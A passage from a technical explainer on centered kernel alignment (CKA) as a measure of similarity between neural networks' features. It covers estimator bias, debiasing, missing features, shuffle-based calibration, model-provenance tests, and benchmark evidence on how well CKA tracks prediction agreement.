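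For models of different widths, the formula becomes

√( d₁d₂ / ((m + d₁ + 1)(m + d₂ + 1)) )

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) tested how the score depends on width. It compared one random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 features with others that had between 10 and 250,000 features. The formula gives 0.07 for 10 features, 0.50 for 1,024 and 0.71 for 250,000, and ordinary CKA also rose with width in the paper's simulations. A user who compared one model with several others could therefore rank the widest as the most similar only because it is the widest. For random features, the score approaches 1 only if both models have many more features than there are inputs.

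### Effective dimension

Real features are usually less affected than random ones, because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. If the features are normally distributed but have unequal or correlated variances, the same derivation gives R/(m + R + 1), where R is the participation ratio defined earlier, the effective number of directions. A model with 8,192 features may have an R of only 50:

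| Probe inputs | Expected score, R = 8,192 | Expected score, R = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.976 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.024 |
| 20,000 | 0.29 | 0.002 |

The bias also shrinks as the true score rises. If the true score is ρ and both models have the same R, ordinary CKA is about

ρ + (1 − ρ) R/(m + R + 1)

When Tang and colleagues removed the bias from scores based on 200 inputs, the average for unrelated language models fell only from 0.718 to 0.646. This formula gives the same drop when R is about 50.

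Standardising the features can increase R sharply. In the earlier example of 768 uncorrelated features, one with a standard deviation of 30 and the others with 1, standardising raises R from about 3.4 to 768. With 200 inputs, the expected score for two unrelated models with such features rises from 0.02 to 0.79. Someone who standardises to reduce the influence of a few large features but doesn't correct the bias could mistake this rise for similarity that those features had hidden.

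R is also hard to measure with few inputs. Computed from the centred features of m inputs, it cannot exceed m − 1, so a value close to m means that the true R may be much larger. The computed values do give the exact size of the bias, however. If one pairs the first model's features with the second model's in every possible order, the average CKA is

√(R₁R₂) / (m − 1)

where R₁ and R₂ come from the probe inputs themselves. This formula does not assume normally distributed features.

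Murphy and colleagues saw the same bias in real measurements. They compared the layers of two image networks with brain activity recorded while people looked at the same pictures. For functional MRI scans of responses to 720 pictures, ordinary CKA was only slightly higher with the correct pairing than after they shuffled the brain responses. For magnetic recordings of brain activity, it was no higher.

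### The debiased estimator

The bias comes from comparing inputs with themselves, so the remedy is to leave those comparisons out. Let K̃ and L̃ be the two Gram matrices with their diagonals set to 0, and let 1 be a column of m ones. The debiased estimate of HSIC is

```
HSICᵤ(K, L) = 1/(m(m − 3)) × [ Tr(K̃L̃)
                               + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((m − 1)(m − 2))
                               − 2 (1ᵀK̃L̃1) / (m − 2) ]
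```

and debiased CKA is

HSICᵤ(K, L) / √( HSICᵤ(K, K) HSICᵤ(L, L) )

The first term in the brackets compares the off-diagonal entries, and the other two do the centring. The formula needs at least four inputs. Centring the features beforehand does not change the result.

With centred features, the Gram matrices are again unnecessary. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the squared lengths of the two models' centred feature vectors for input i. The expression in brackets then simplifies to

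S(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² − m/(m − 2) · Σaᵢbᵢ + (Σaᵢ)(Σbᵢ) / ((m − 1)(m − 2))

and debiased CKA is S(X, Y)/√(S(X, X) S(Y, Y)). Compared with the ordinary calculation, this requires only the squared lengths in addition.

Four photographs are enough to see the correction at work. There are three ways to divide them into two pairs. If one model's labelling is (A,A,B,B), one of the three possible labellings for the other model is identical to it and two cut across it:

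| Second labelling | Ordinary CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| (A,A,B,B) | 1 | 1 |
| (A,B,A,B) | 0 | −0.5 |
| (A,B,B,A) | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0 |

A second model that chose its labelling at random would score 0.33 on average with ordinary CKA and 0 with the debiased version. The debiased score can average 0 because it is sometimes negative. It ranges from −1 to 1, whereas ordinary CKA cannot fall below 0.

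A negative score means that the models' features match less well than those of unrelated models do on average, not that the models make opposite distinctions. For unrelated models and many independent inputs, the standard deviation of the debiased score is about √2/m, where m is the number of inputs. This is 0.007 for 200 inputs, so a score of −0.005 is unremarkable. An average of several scores should include the negative ones, because replacing them with 0 brings back an upward bias.

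Murphy and colleagues found in simulations that debiased CKA stayed near 0 at every width. RV2, a simpler statistic that sets the diagonals to 0 without the further adjustments, also stayed near 0, but it works only with linear kernels. In the comparison with brain scans, debiased CKA was about 0 after shuffling and slightly positive with the correct pairing. Tang and colleagues measured a debiased score of 0.001 with 200 inputs and 8,192 random features.

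The debiased score is still a cosine, between two matrices that have zeros on the diagonal and are centred slightly differently from usual. A table of these scores between many models on the same inputs therefore has no negative eigenvalues. Huang and colleagues prove this property for ordinary KA and need it because they treat their table as a covariance matrix.

### When some of the features are missing

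Having too few features causes the opposite error, lowering the score. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that this happens even with the debiased estimator. Features may be missing because someone kept only 100 of 2,048 to save space, or because a provider returned only part of each vector.

The error arises in the denominator. ‖XᵀX‖² adds up the squared inner products between all pairs of one model's features, including each feature paired with itself. These self-pairs are large, and with few features they make up much of the total. The numerator has no self-pairs, because it always combines a feature of one model with a feature of the other. If the user has recorded Q₁ and Q₂ randomly chosen features, scaled to equal variance, debiased CKA is on average about

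CKA / √( (1 + (R₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (R₂ − 1)/Q₂) )

where R₁ and R₂ are the participation ratios of the complete sets of features. If R is 50 for both models and the user keeps 100 features of each, a true score of 0.9 becomes about 0.60. The factor closely resembles the one derived earlier for random heads, whose outputs are also a small sample of what the features contain.

Chun and colleagues confirmed the formula in simulations where two populations of features encoded the same directions equally strongly, so the true score was 1. With 300 directions and 200 recorded features from each population, the formula gives 0.40. They also split electrodes in one visual area of a monkey's brain into two sets and compared the sets. The true score should again be 1, but ordinary and debiased CKA both fell well below 1 and depended strongly on the number of electrodes.

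Chun and colleagues argue that debiasing removes CKA's sensitivity to the number of features only when the correct score is 0, in reply to Murphy and colleagues, who had presented it as the solution. Missing features multiply the score by a factor, and 0 times any factor is 0, so the error does not appear in simulations with unrelated random matrices, where the correct score is 0.

Their correction leaves out the self-pairs. With many inputs, this amounts to averaging only the Q(Q − 1) off-diagonal squared entries of XᵀX instead of all Q², and doing the same for YᵀY. The numerator becomes the average squared entry of XᵀY. The full estimator also leaves out comparisons of inputs with themselves, so it corrects both errors. In the monkey data, it stayed close to 1 even with very few electrodes. It still has a small bias, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not unbiased, and it can exceed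 1 because it is no longer a cosine.

The charity does not need this correction because it has every feature the two heads would receive, and those are all it wants to compare. If it has to shorten the vectors, it can keep the leading principal components (the directions in which the features vary most) rather than a random selection of features. CKA depends on squared variances, so the discarded directions would have contributed little to the score.

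## Deciding whether a score is high

Whether a CKA of 0.7 is high depends on how unrelated models score in the same study. In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the language model Llama-2-7B with unrelated models on 200 questions from TruthfulQA and found scores of about 0.22 at layer 18. Tang and colleagues later applied the same method to newer models, again at layer 18 with 200 TruthfulQA questions, and unrelated pairs averaged 0.73.

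The cause of this gap is unclear, but the newer models may have had more similar training data. How the features were prepared may also matter. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), which reproduces REEF, describes standardising every feature as part of the method, and that step alone can change a score considerably. Scores also depend on the inputs. Zhang and colleagues found that models derived from Llama-2-7B scored about 0.8 higher than unrelated ones on TruthfulQA, but only about 0.5 higher on ToxiGen, another collection of text.

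Gröger, Wen and Brbić point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that such scores have no ground-truth scale. The charity has to make its own scale by computing other scores on the same photographs, with the same layers and estimator.

| Comparison | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Shuffled pairings | A match that comes only from having few inputs or many features |
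| Untrained copies | Similarity that the inputs and architectures produce without training |
| Models that differ only in seed | The assumption that any score below 1 means a different task |
| Pairs whose relation is known | The possibility that the score does not respond to relatedness on these inputs |

### Shuffled pairings

The charity keeps the first model's feature vectors in order and shuffles the second model's, so that most photographs now sit next to the features of a different photograph. Each model's features keep their number and variances, and only the correspondence disappears. Gröger and colleagues turn this into a test:

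1. Compute the score s with the correct pairing.
2. Shuffle K times, for example 200, and compute the score each time.
3. Calculate p = (1 + the number of shuffled scores that are at least s)/(K + 1).
4. Sort all K + 1 scores and take the one 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. The calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

With ordinary CKA, step 4 corrects the small-sample bias. If τ were 0.21, a score of 0.718 would become 0.64.

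Debiased CKA needs little further correction. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Plato to Aristotle* that, over all possible shuffles of m inputs, the score's mean is exactly 0 and its variance is 2/(m(m − 3)). With 200 inputs, a score of 0.05 is seven standard deviations above chance, so even a very weak relation can pass this test.

The test assumes that if the models are unrelated, every ordering of the inputs is equally likely. Bursts of nearly identical photographs break this assumption. In the earlier example of 100 bursts of ten, two unrelated models scored about 0.95. Shuffling single photographs would give scores near 0, so 0.95 would look highly significant. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for grouped inputs. If the charity moves each burst as a block, the shuffled scores are also about 0.95, so the original score is no longer evidence that the models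 are related.

Anyone who reports the highest score over many pairs of layers must also take the highest score within each shuffle, applying the same shuffle to every layer. This calibration can still distort comparisons between models. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models with language models and found that the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. Shi and colleagues show that calibration itself can cause such a drop, because the threshold depends on the pair of layers with the largest small-sample bias. For three LLaMA models of different sizes, calibration changed the correlation between size and score from 0.68 to −0.85. In all four model families they tested, the corresponding correlation for debiased CKA changed by 0.06 or less. Choosing the layer in advance and using debiased CKA is therefore safer than calibrating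 the highest score.

Mismatched inputs are also useful for comparing outputs directly. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the text that two language models produce for the same prompts. Their responses can look similar just because some tokens are common everywhere, so it sets a baseline by pairing one model's response to a prompt with the other's response to a different prompt, 200 times for each pair of models. It then reports how far the similarity between responses to the same prompt exceeds this baseline.

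### Untrained copies

Tang and colleagues used untrained copies to measure similarity before training. They took seven separately developed language models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and three Qwen models, and computed debiased CKA for each pair on 200 TruthfulQA questions, using the vector of each question's last token. The 21 pairs scored between 0.61 and 0.80, with a mean of 0.69. The highest score, 0.798, was for two Qwen2.5 models of different sizes from the same developer, so the pairs are unrelated only in the sense that neither model derives from the other.

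They then replaced all the parameters with random values and repeated the measurement. Most pairs scored between 0.31 and 0.54, a few scored higher, and the average was 0.46. So untrained networks can score almost 0.5 even with the small-sample bias removed. A likely reason is that input questions that share words start out with similar vectors, and a random network can preserve some of that similarity, as Cui and colleagues found with images.

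The rise from 0.46 to 0.69 is good evidence that training made these models more similar. But the difference of 0.23 does not measure how much similarity training added, because training replaces the random features and may remove the resemblance between them. Zhang and colleagues found low scores between Llama-2-7B and two models with the same architecture but different training data, OpenLLaMA-7B and Amber, so sharing an architecture does not by itself keep scores high after training.

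The charity can make the same comparison if it can rebuild both architectures. It should use several random initialisations, since one pair of random networks may be unusual.

### Models that differ only in seed

Shuffled pairings and untrained copies show how high a score can be without a learned relation. Models trained on the same data for the same task, from different random seeds, are about as closely related as separately trained models can be, so their scores give a practical maximum. If such pairs score 0.75 on the charity's photographs, then a score of 0.7 between the species and habitat models is close to that maximum.

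Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, used the difference between models trained from different seeds as the smallest difference worth detecting. They deleted principal components from the final-layer features of the language model BERT, starting with the smallest, and compared the remaining features with the originals. CKA did not fall below its level between seeds until they had deleted 97% of the components, leaving about 23 of 768. By then, the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%.

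Another measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, rotates one set of features to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. It detected the change after about 85% of the components had been deleted, when accuracy was 70%. CKA can therefore be as high as the score between seeds even when a lot of information in low-variance directions has been lost.

The charity can't retrain its own models without their training data, so it would need public models of a similar type that differ only in random seed. The score between those models would be a rough guide to the practical maximum for its own pair.

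### Pairs whose relation is known

Pairs of models trained on tasks with a known relation can show whether higher scores go with closer relations in a given setting. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) trained small models to recognise 16 mathematical properties of permutations (reorderings of a list), with three seeds for each property. CKA averaged 0.1375 for the eight pairs of properties that the researchers had designated as related and 0.0903 for the other 112 pairs. Shuffling the property names 100,000 times and recalculating the difference gave a p-value of 0.015. A score of 0.14 is typical of related tasks in this setting, though it would look negligible on its own.

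At the other extreme, *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) tested similarity measures on models with identical outputs. It rescaled individual neurons in image classifiers and adjusted the later weights to compensate, so every prediction stayed the same. None of the eight measures that returned a value showed an exact match. To see why CKA can miss the match, suppose a model has two uncorrelated features with equal variance. Tripling one and dividing its weights in the head by three leaves every logit unchanged, but the CKA between the old and new features is only 0.78.

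The charity could make its own set of known pairs, using two public species classifiers as a related pair and a species classifier with an image compression detector as a pair with little in common.

### Shared origin and related outputs

Zhang and colleagues developed REEF to test whether one developer had built a language model from another's, which is a different question from the charity's. Most models derived from Llama-2-7B scored above 0.9, and one scored 0.996 even after further training on 700 billion tokens. Their main results table divides scores into groups at 0.5 and 0.8, and they counted scores of 0.62 and 0.67 as successful identifications of models that had contributed to a merged model. Tang and colleagues, following earlier work, treat pairs scoring below 0.5 as unrelated.

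They tested that threshold on the base and instruct versions of each of the seven models. An instruct version is the base model trained further to follow instructions, so the two share an origin.

| Pairs among the 14 models, at layer 18 | Mean ordinary CKA | Mean debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Base and instruct versions of one model | 0.843 | 0.801 |
| All other pairs | 0.718 | 0.646 |

With ordinary CKA, all the other pairs scored above 0.5. The two groups' scores overlapped even after debiasing. Base Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.685 with base Qwen2.5-7B, but 0.674 with its own instruct version. In a larger test with 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, REEF with a threshold of 0.5 classified every pair as related.

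Those 672 results are false alarms for someone looking for copied models, but they may be correct answers to the charity's question. Separately trained language models all learn to predict the next token, often from similar text, so their predictions may well be related regardless of who trained them. These scores alone don't show that the predictions are related, because they compare internal vectors from layer 18 and not the features that the heads receive.

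A shared origin doesn't guarantee related outputs either. Suppose two developers download the same feature extractor and leave it unchanged, then one trains a head to predict species and the other trains a head to predict image quality. The CKA between their features is exactly 1, which correctly indicates a common origin, but their predictions may be unrelated.

Other methods are better for deciding whether two models share an origin. In the larger test, two methods that compare the models' weights gave no false alarms at the 0.5 threshold and detected 92% and 94% of the related pairs, although one could not handle models with compressed weights. Tang and colleagues' own method, TrFP, which compares how strongly each layer changes the internal vector, classified every pair correctly.

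### Ranking instead of setting a threshold

Scores computed in the same way on the same inputs are easier to compare with one another than with a fixed number. If a change of inputs raises every score by 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 may stop working, but the ranking of the model pairs stays the same. *Beyond QA Matching* ranked candidates by REEF score, without a threshold, to look for the parent of each of 22 language models. The candidates included close relatives. The true parent came first for 15 models and in the top three for 21.

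The charity could compute the score of its species model with the habitat model and with 20 other public image models. Finding that the habitat model ranks second would be more informative than a score of 0.7 alone. The charity should use debiased CKA, so that wide models don't score higher just because they are wide. It should also include some pairs whose relation is known, because one candidate will rank first even if none is related.

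### Putting an interval on the score

Two pairs of models with similar scores may switch order in the ranking when the charity uses different photographs. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) recommends measuring this variability with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws inputs at random with replacement and recomputes the score. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* did this 500 times with 10,000 ImageNet photographs in each sample, and linear CKA was stable for all pairs of models. CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel varied more between samples, even with 30,000 photographs in each.

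With small probe sets, the bootstrap brings back the bias that debiased CKA removes. Drawing with replacement selects some photographs more than once, and the copies have identical features within each model. In a bootstrap sample of m inputs, an average of m − 1 off-diagonal entries in each Gram matrix compare a photograph with itself, almost as many as the m diagonal entries that the debiased estimator leaves out. With 200 inputs and an effective dimension of 50, the debiased CKA of two unrelated models would average about 0.20 across bootstrap samples instead of 0.

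Half-samples avoid the problem:

1. Draw half the photographs at random without replacement. If the set contains bursts, draw half the bursts and keep each one whole.
2. Compute debiased CKA on that half.
3. Repeat 1,000 times and take the standard deviation of the results.
4. Report the score from the full set, plus or minus two of these standard deviations, as an approximate 95% interval.

The variance across half-samples estimates the variance of the full-set score without further scaling. If the variance of a score from m independent inputs is about σ²/m, the variance across half-samples from the same set is about σ²(2/m − 1/m) = σ²/m. This approximation is unreliable for scores near 0, where the shuffle test is more suitable.

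To compare two pairs of models, the charity should compute both scores on each half-sample and find the standard deviation of their difference. The two scores for Qwen3-1.7B differed by only 0.011. If each model had a single normally distributed feature, a score of 0.68 from 200 inputs would have a standard error of about 0.04. Scores that depend on many directions usually vary less, but a gap of 0.011 is still too small to trust without the half-sample check.

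The interval covers only the choice of photographs from the same source. It doesn't allow for new cameras, another layer or another training seed.

### When distances change but their order does not

Even a precisely estimated low score doesn't rule out close agreement between two models. Shi and colleagues show that two models can rank all the distances between inputs in the same order and still have a low CKA.

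Suppose the charity has eight photographs from two habitats, with two species in each habitat and two photographs of each species. In the first model, all the feature vectors have length 1. Their inner products are 0.9 for photographs of the same species, 0.5 for different species in the same habitat, and 0 for different habitats. A second model replaces each inner product K with

exp(β(K − 1))

where β is a positive number. A squared distance D then becomes 2 − 2exp(−βD/2), which always increases with D, so the distances keep their order and every photograph keeps the same nearest neighbour. With β = 10, however, the three inner products become 0.37, 0.007 and almost 0, and the CKA between the models is 0.79.

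As β increases, all the photographs become almost equally distant from one another, and ordinary CKA approaches √(R/(m − 1)), where R is the first model's participation ratio and m is the number of inputs. This limit is 0.61 for the eight photographs and 0.05 for 20,000 inputs with R = 50.

Shi and colleagues prove that training can produce this kind of distortion in a simplified model, where two training objectives produce distances in the same order but with different spacing. They found little sign of it in 136 real pairs of vision and language models. For each pair, they predicted one model's squared distances from the other's, first with a straight line and then with a curve that could take any increasing shape. The curve explained a median of only 0.04% or 0.12% more of the discrepancy, depending on the layer. The models therefore differed mainly in how they arranged the inputs, not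 in how they spaced the same arrangement. The experiment did not include pairs of classifiers like the charity's.

The charity can check its own pair by finding each photograph's ten nearest neighbours in each model and counting how many neighbours match. With 1,000 photographs, about 1% of the neighbours would match if the models were unrelated. If the overlap is far higher than that but CKA is low, the models place many of the same photographs close together, and the low score may come from a difference in spacing.

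## How well the score tracks predictions in experiments

To test whether models with more similar features also make more similar predictions, researchers need access to the models' heads, so that they can compare each pair's predictions as well as its features. Reference scores, such as those from shuffled pairings, can only show that two models' features are unusually similar.

### Pairs that differ only in seed

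Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of this kind in *ReSi*, a benchmark that covers 24 similarity measures, 14 network architectures and seven data sets of graphs, text and images. For each combination of architecture and data set, they took ten models that differ only in random seed, which gives 45 pairs. They compared each pair's features from the last layer before the head. They also compared the pair's predictions, using prediction disagreement and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the predicted probabilities and is 0 when they are identical. They then calculated the rank correlation between feature similarity and prediction similarity. A value of 1 means that pairs with more similar features always have more similar predictions, and 0 means no such tendency.

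In the example results, the correlation between CKA and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.58 for GraphSAGE (a network that classifies the nodes of a graph), 0.48 for BERT on film reviews, and 0.30 for the image classifier ResNet18. If the values are roughly normally distributed and two model pairs are picked at random, the pair with the higher CKA also has the more similar predictions about 70% of the time for GraphSAGE, 67% for BERT and 60% for ResNet18, compared with 50% by chance. With 45 independent pairs, a correlation of 0.30 would have a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.55. The real uncertainty is larger because the 45 pairs are made from only ten models.

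Prediction disagreement is not quite the quantity that the charity wants. Klabunde and colleagues point out in an earlier survey that a measure that ignores the order of the classes cannot distinguish two models that put all their probability on different classes. Prediction alignment is such a measure, so it can be 1 even when the models disagree on every input. But models that differ only in seed are unlikely to swap whole classes, so the two quantities should rank pairs of such models in much the same order.

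### Results for all 30 combinations

The correlations in the GraphSAGE and BERT examples are stronger than is typical. Across all 30 combinations of architecture and data set, the median correlation between CKA and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.29, and the median for prediction disagreement is about half that.

| Data | Combinations | Jensen–Shannon divergence, median (range) | Disagreement, median (range) |
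|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 10 | 0.15 (−0.25 to 0.58) | 0.07 (−0.21 to 0.53) |
| Text | 6 | 0.34 (0.08 to 0.52) | 0.51 (−0.01 to 0.58) |
| ImageNet-100 photographs | 7 | 0.04 (−0.13 to 0.30) | 0.01 (−0.24 to 0.37) |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 7 | 0.47 (0.13 to 0.89) | 0.17 (−0.31 to 0.80) |
| All | 30 | 0.29 (−0.25 to 0.89) | 0.15 (−0.31 to 0.80) |

How well CKA works depends on more than the architecture. For the image classifier ViT-B/32, the correlation with the divergence is 0.81 on CIFAR-100 but 0.04 on ImageNet-100. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the correlation with disagreement is −0.31, so pairs with more similar features tended to disagree on more images.

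The highest value, 0.89, is for ViT-L/32 on CIFAR-100. For the same models, CKA has a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in accuracy, so some of the ten were probably much less accurate than the others. This may explain the high value, because both the features and the predictions of the weaker models would differ from those of the rest.

The choice of vector also affects the correlation with disagreement. BERT and its smaller relative ALBERT pass the vector of one special token to the head. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced it with the mean over all tokens, the correlation rose from −0.01 to 0.33 for BERT on MNLI, a data set of sentence pairs, but fell from 0.57 to 0.16 for ALBERT.

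Correlations this low do not settle the charity's question, for two reasons. Each model in the benchmark has its own head, so some of the difference between predictions comes from the heads, and even a perfect measure of features would miss it. More importantly, models that differ only in seed have similar features, and a narrow range of similarity lowers the correlation. Suppose the correlation across all kinds of model pairs is 0.9. If CKA varies only a fifth as much among pairs that differ in seed, and the relation is linear with the same scatter, the correlation among those pairs is about 0.38.

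Klabunde and colleagues chose such similar models so that other differences would not confound the result. This makes their benchmark a hard test, and CKA may do better at telling closely related models from unrelated ones. But the benchmark's prediction tests do not show this, because they include no pairs of models with different label sets.

### Models trained on random labels

Another test in the benchmark comes closer to comparing different tasks. The researchers trained groups of five models on the same inputs but randomized a different share of the labels for each group. For ResNet18, the shares were 0%, 50% and 75%. They then checked whether each measure scored pairs from the same group higher than pairs from different groups, using the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking gives 1. With three groups of five, 30 of the 105 pairs are from the same group, so a random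 ranking gives about 0.29.

In the example results, CKA reached 0.66 for GraphSAGE, 0.59 for BERT and 1.00 for ResNet18. These values also depend on the data. The ResNet18 result falls from 1.00 on ImageNet-100 to 0.45 on CIFAR-100.

A high value on this test does not show that the measure would succeed at the charity's task. In the graph experiments, each seed also produced a different set of random labels. Two models trained on completely random labels therefore learned unrelated tasks, but the test counts them as similar because they belong to the same group. A measure that tracked label alignment would give such a pair a low score, which would lower its result on the test. If it ranked all pairs trained on correct labels first and the rest at random, it would get only about 0.61. The test measures whether the way a model was trained, such as whether it had to memorise its labels, can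 be inferred from its features, not whether two labellings are related.

### Other measures and several layers

No measure in the benchmark did best everywhere. Over all six of its tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. The example results for the Jensen–Shannon divergence show how much the order changes:

| Measure | GraphSAGE | BERT | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
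| CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Distance correlation | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Representational similarity analysis | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| GULP | 0.38 | −0.30 | 0.07 |

Distance correlation is close to CKA but uses distances between inputs instead of inner products. Jaccard similarity measures how much each input's nearest neighbours overlap between the two models, similar to the neighbour count suggested above as a check on a low CKA. Representational similarity analysis, which Dwivedi and Roig used, correlates two tables of dissimilarities. For anyone who cares mainly about differences in output, Klabunde and colleagues recommend Jaccard similarity for images, distance correlation for text and representational similarity analysis for graphs. Since the charity has photographs, it has good reason to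 compute the neighbour overlap alongside CKA, whether or not CKA is low.

GULP's poor result for BERT is surprising because the GULP distance limits how far two fitted readouts can differ on any target. But GULP gives low-variance directions more weight than CKA does. According to Ding and colleagues, changing the random seed adds noise mainly in the less important directions, so GULP may be measuring differences that the trained heads hardly use.

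All these measures compare a single layer of each model. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) reused the benchmark to test whether combining layers works better. Its method shifts and rescales each layer's centred Gram matrix so that it has no negative entries and every row sums to 1. Each row then gives the probabilities of moving from one input to the others in a random walk. Multiplying the matrices from several layers gives one matrix for the whole network.

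The procedure is simpler than it sounds. If C₁ and C₂ are the centred Gram matrices of two layers, J is the matrix with 1/m in every entry, and α₁ and α₂ are the rescaling factors, then

(J + α₂C₂)(J + α₁C₁) = J + α₁α₂C₂C₁

because the rows and columns of a centred matrix sum to 0, which removes the mixed terms. Centring then removes J, and the constant α₁α₂ doesn't affect a cosine. In effect, the method compares the products of the layers' centred Gram matrices.

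For SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, combining layers raised the correlation with the Jensen–Shannon divergence on film reviews from 0.52 for CKA to 0.66. The version based on distance correlation reached 0.74. For BERT on the same data, combining layers lowered the correlation from 0.48 to 0.40. Khandait and Gerken also found that the deepest layers best predicted differences in output, while layers spread through the network best predicted differences in accuracy. The charity has no predictions to guide its choice of layers, so it cannot count on combining them to improve the correlation.

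### Earlier tests against accuracy

Before this benchmark, Ding and colleagues had tested similarity measures against differences in accuracy. They collected a set of feature matrices and used the most accurate one as the reference. For every other matrix, they calculated its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy, and then the rank correlation between the two. Depending on the test, accuracy meant that of a linear classifier fitted to the features or that of the complete model on unusual inputs.

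They compared CKA with the orthogonal Procrustes distance and with PWCCA, which looks for correlated directions in the two sets of features.

| What varies | Accuracy measured on | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer of BERT | Matching questions to answers | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer of BERT | Film reviews | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Seed and number of deleted components, BERT | Film reviews | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
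| Fine-tuning seed of BERT | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds of BERT | Sentences with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds of BERT | Sentences with numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Seed of an image classifier | Corrupted images | 0.04 | 0.06 | – |

The high correlations at the top come from comparing different layers. Early and late layers of BERT differ greatly in both features and accuracy, so any reasonable measure should detect the pattern. The correlations are far lower when only the random seed varies, as in the later benchmark.

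The test with misleading sentence pairs is the most encouraging of the tests that vary only the seed. Its 100 models had similar accuracy on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs that share many words but in which the first sentence does not imply the second. Ding and colleagues computed the features from ordinary sentences only, so the similarity scores carried some information about behaviour on inputs outside the probe set.

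CKA was clearly the weakest of the three measures when the researchers deleted principal components. This fits the earlier finding that CKA registered a change in BERT's last layer only after they had removed 97% of the components. The formula explains why. If μᵢ is the variance along component i, the CKA between the original features and a copy that keeps only the r largest components is

√( Σᵢ≤ᵣ μᵢ² / Σ μᵢ² )

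Because the variances are squared, small components barely affect this ratio. Suppose a layer has 768 components and the variance of the i-th is proportional to 1/i. Keeping only the 23 largest leaves 52% of the total variance, but CKA between the original and reduced layers is still 0.987. The squared Procrustes distance for the same change is 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 2, because it sums squared differences between standard deviations, which gives small components more weight.

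Procrustes is not the better choice for every purpose. In the later benchmark's 45-pair tests, its correlation with output differences was lower than CKA's for BERT on film reviews and for ResNet18 on ImageNet-100. The deletion test favours measures that are sensitive to small components because a fitted classifier can use those components, but a head trained for another purpose may not.

### Why similar accuracy is not agreement

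The difference between two models' accuracies is a poor guide to how often they disagree, because it sets only a lower limit. Models with accuracies of 80% and 63% must give different labels to at least 17% of the inputs. Two species classifiers that are both 90% accurate never disagree if they make the same mistakes, but they disagree on 20% of the photographs if their mistakes fall on different ones.

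In the benchmark of Klabunde and colleagues, CKA was compared with two measures over 30 combinations of models that differ only in seed. Its median correlation is 0.04 with the difference in accuracy and 0.29 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A test against accuracy alone would have made CKA seem almost uninformative about the models' behaviour.

Shkolnikov (2026) compared eight vision models on photographs of hands and found almost no relation between CKA and differences in accuracy. For each model, a linear readout predicted how far the five fingers were bent, and its accuracy was the share of variance explained (R²). Over the 28 pairs of models, the rank correlation between CKA and the difference in R² was 0.03 (p = 0.88). DINOv2 and DINOv3 had a CKA of 0.88 but differed by 0.033 in R², while SigLIP 2 and CLIP had a CKA of only 0.41 but differed by 0.008.

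These results show that dissimilar features can support equally accurate readouts. Shkolnikov suggests this is because the readout needs only five numbers from about a thousand features, and many different sets of features can supply them. The remaining features may vary in ways unrelated to fingers, which lowers CKA without affecting accuracy. This matches the earlier argument that a low score is weak evidence against related predictions.

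The experiment does not show whether the readouts agreed with one another. If two readouts each explain 55% of the variance in one finger's angle, the correlation between their predictions can be anywhere from 0.10 to 1. Pairs with a high CKA may have been near the top of that range and pairs with a low CKA near the bottom, even if the two models in each pair had the same R². Five of the eight models also had R² values between 0.547 and 0.559, so many of the R² differences that went into the correlation were tiny.

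The stitching experiment by Almudévar and Ortega, described earlier, also measured accuracy rather than agreement. It therefore supports the claim that features carry the information a head needs better than it supports the claim that two models make the same predictions.

### Grouping and selecting checkpoints

Huang and colleagues had only indirect evidence for replacing labels with features. They first checked whether the scores grouped models for similar tasks. They computed KA for every pair among 34 language-model checkpoints, then applied hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups. The T5 models, which all turn one text into another, clustered together, as did the BERT models. Longformer was very close to RoBERTa; both learned to fill in masked words, although their attention mechanisms differ. A copy of RoBERTa fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies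 another was far from the original.

Most of these groups have another possible explanation, because models in the same family usually share training data, a tokenizer and much of their architecture as well as a task. Longformer's training, for example, started from RoBERTa's weights. Cases that separate task from family are more informative. The fine-tuned RoBERTa supports the method, since it belongs to the same family as the original but has a different task. The two GPT checkpoints discussed earlier count against it, because they have the same task but scored as very different.

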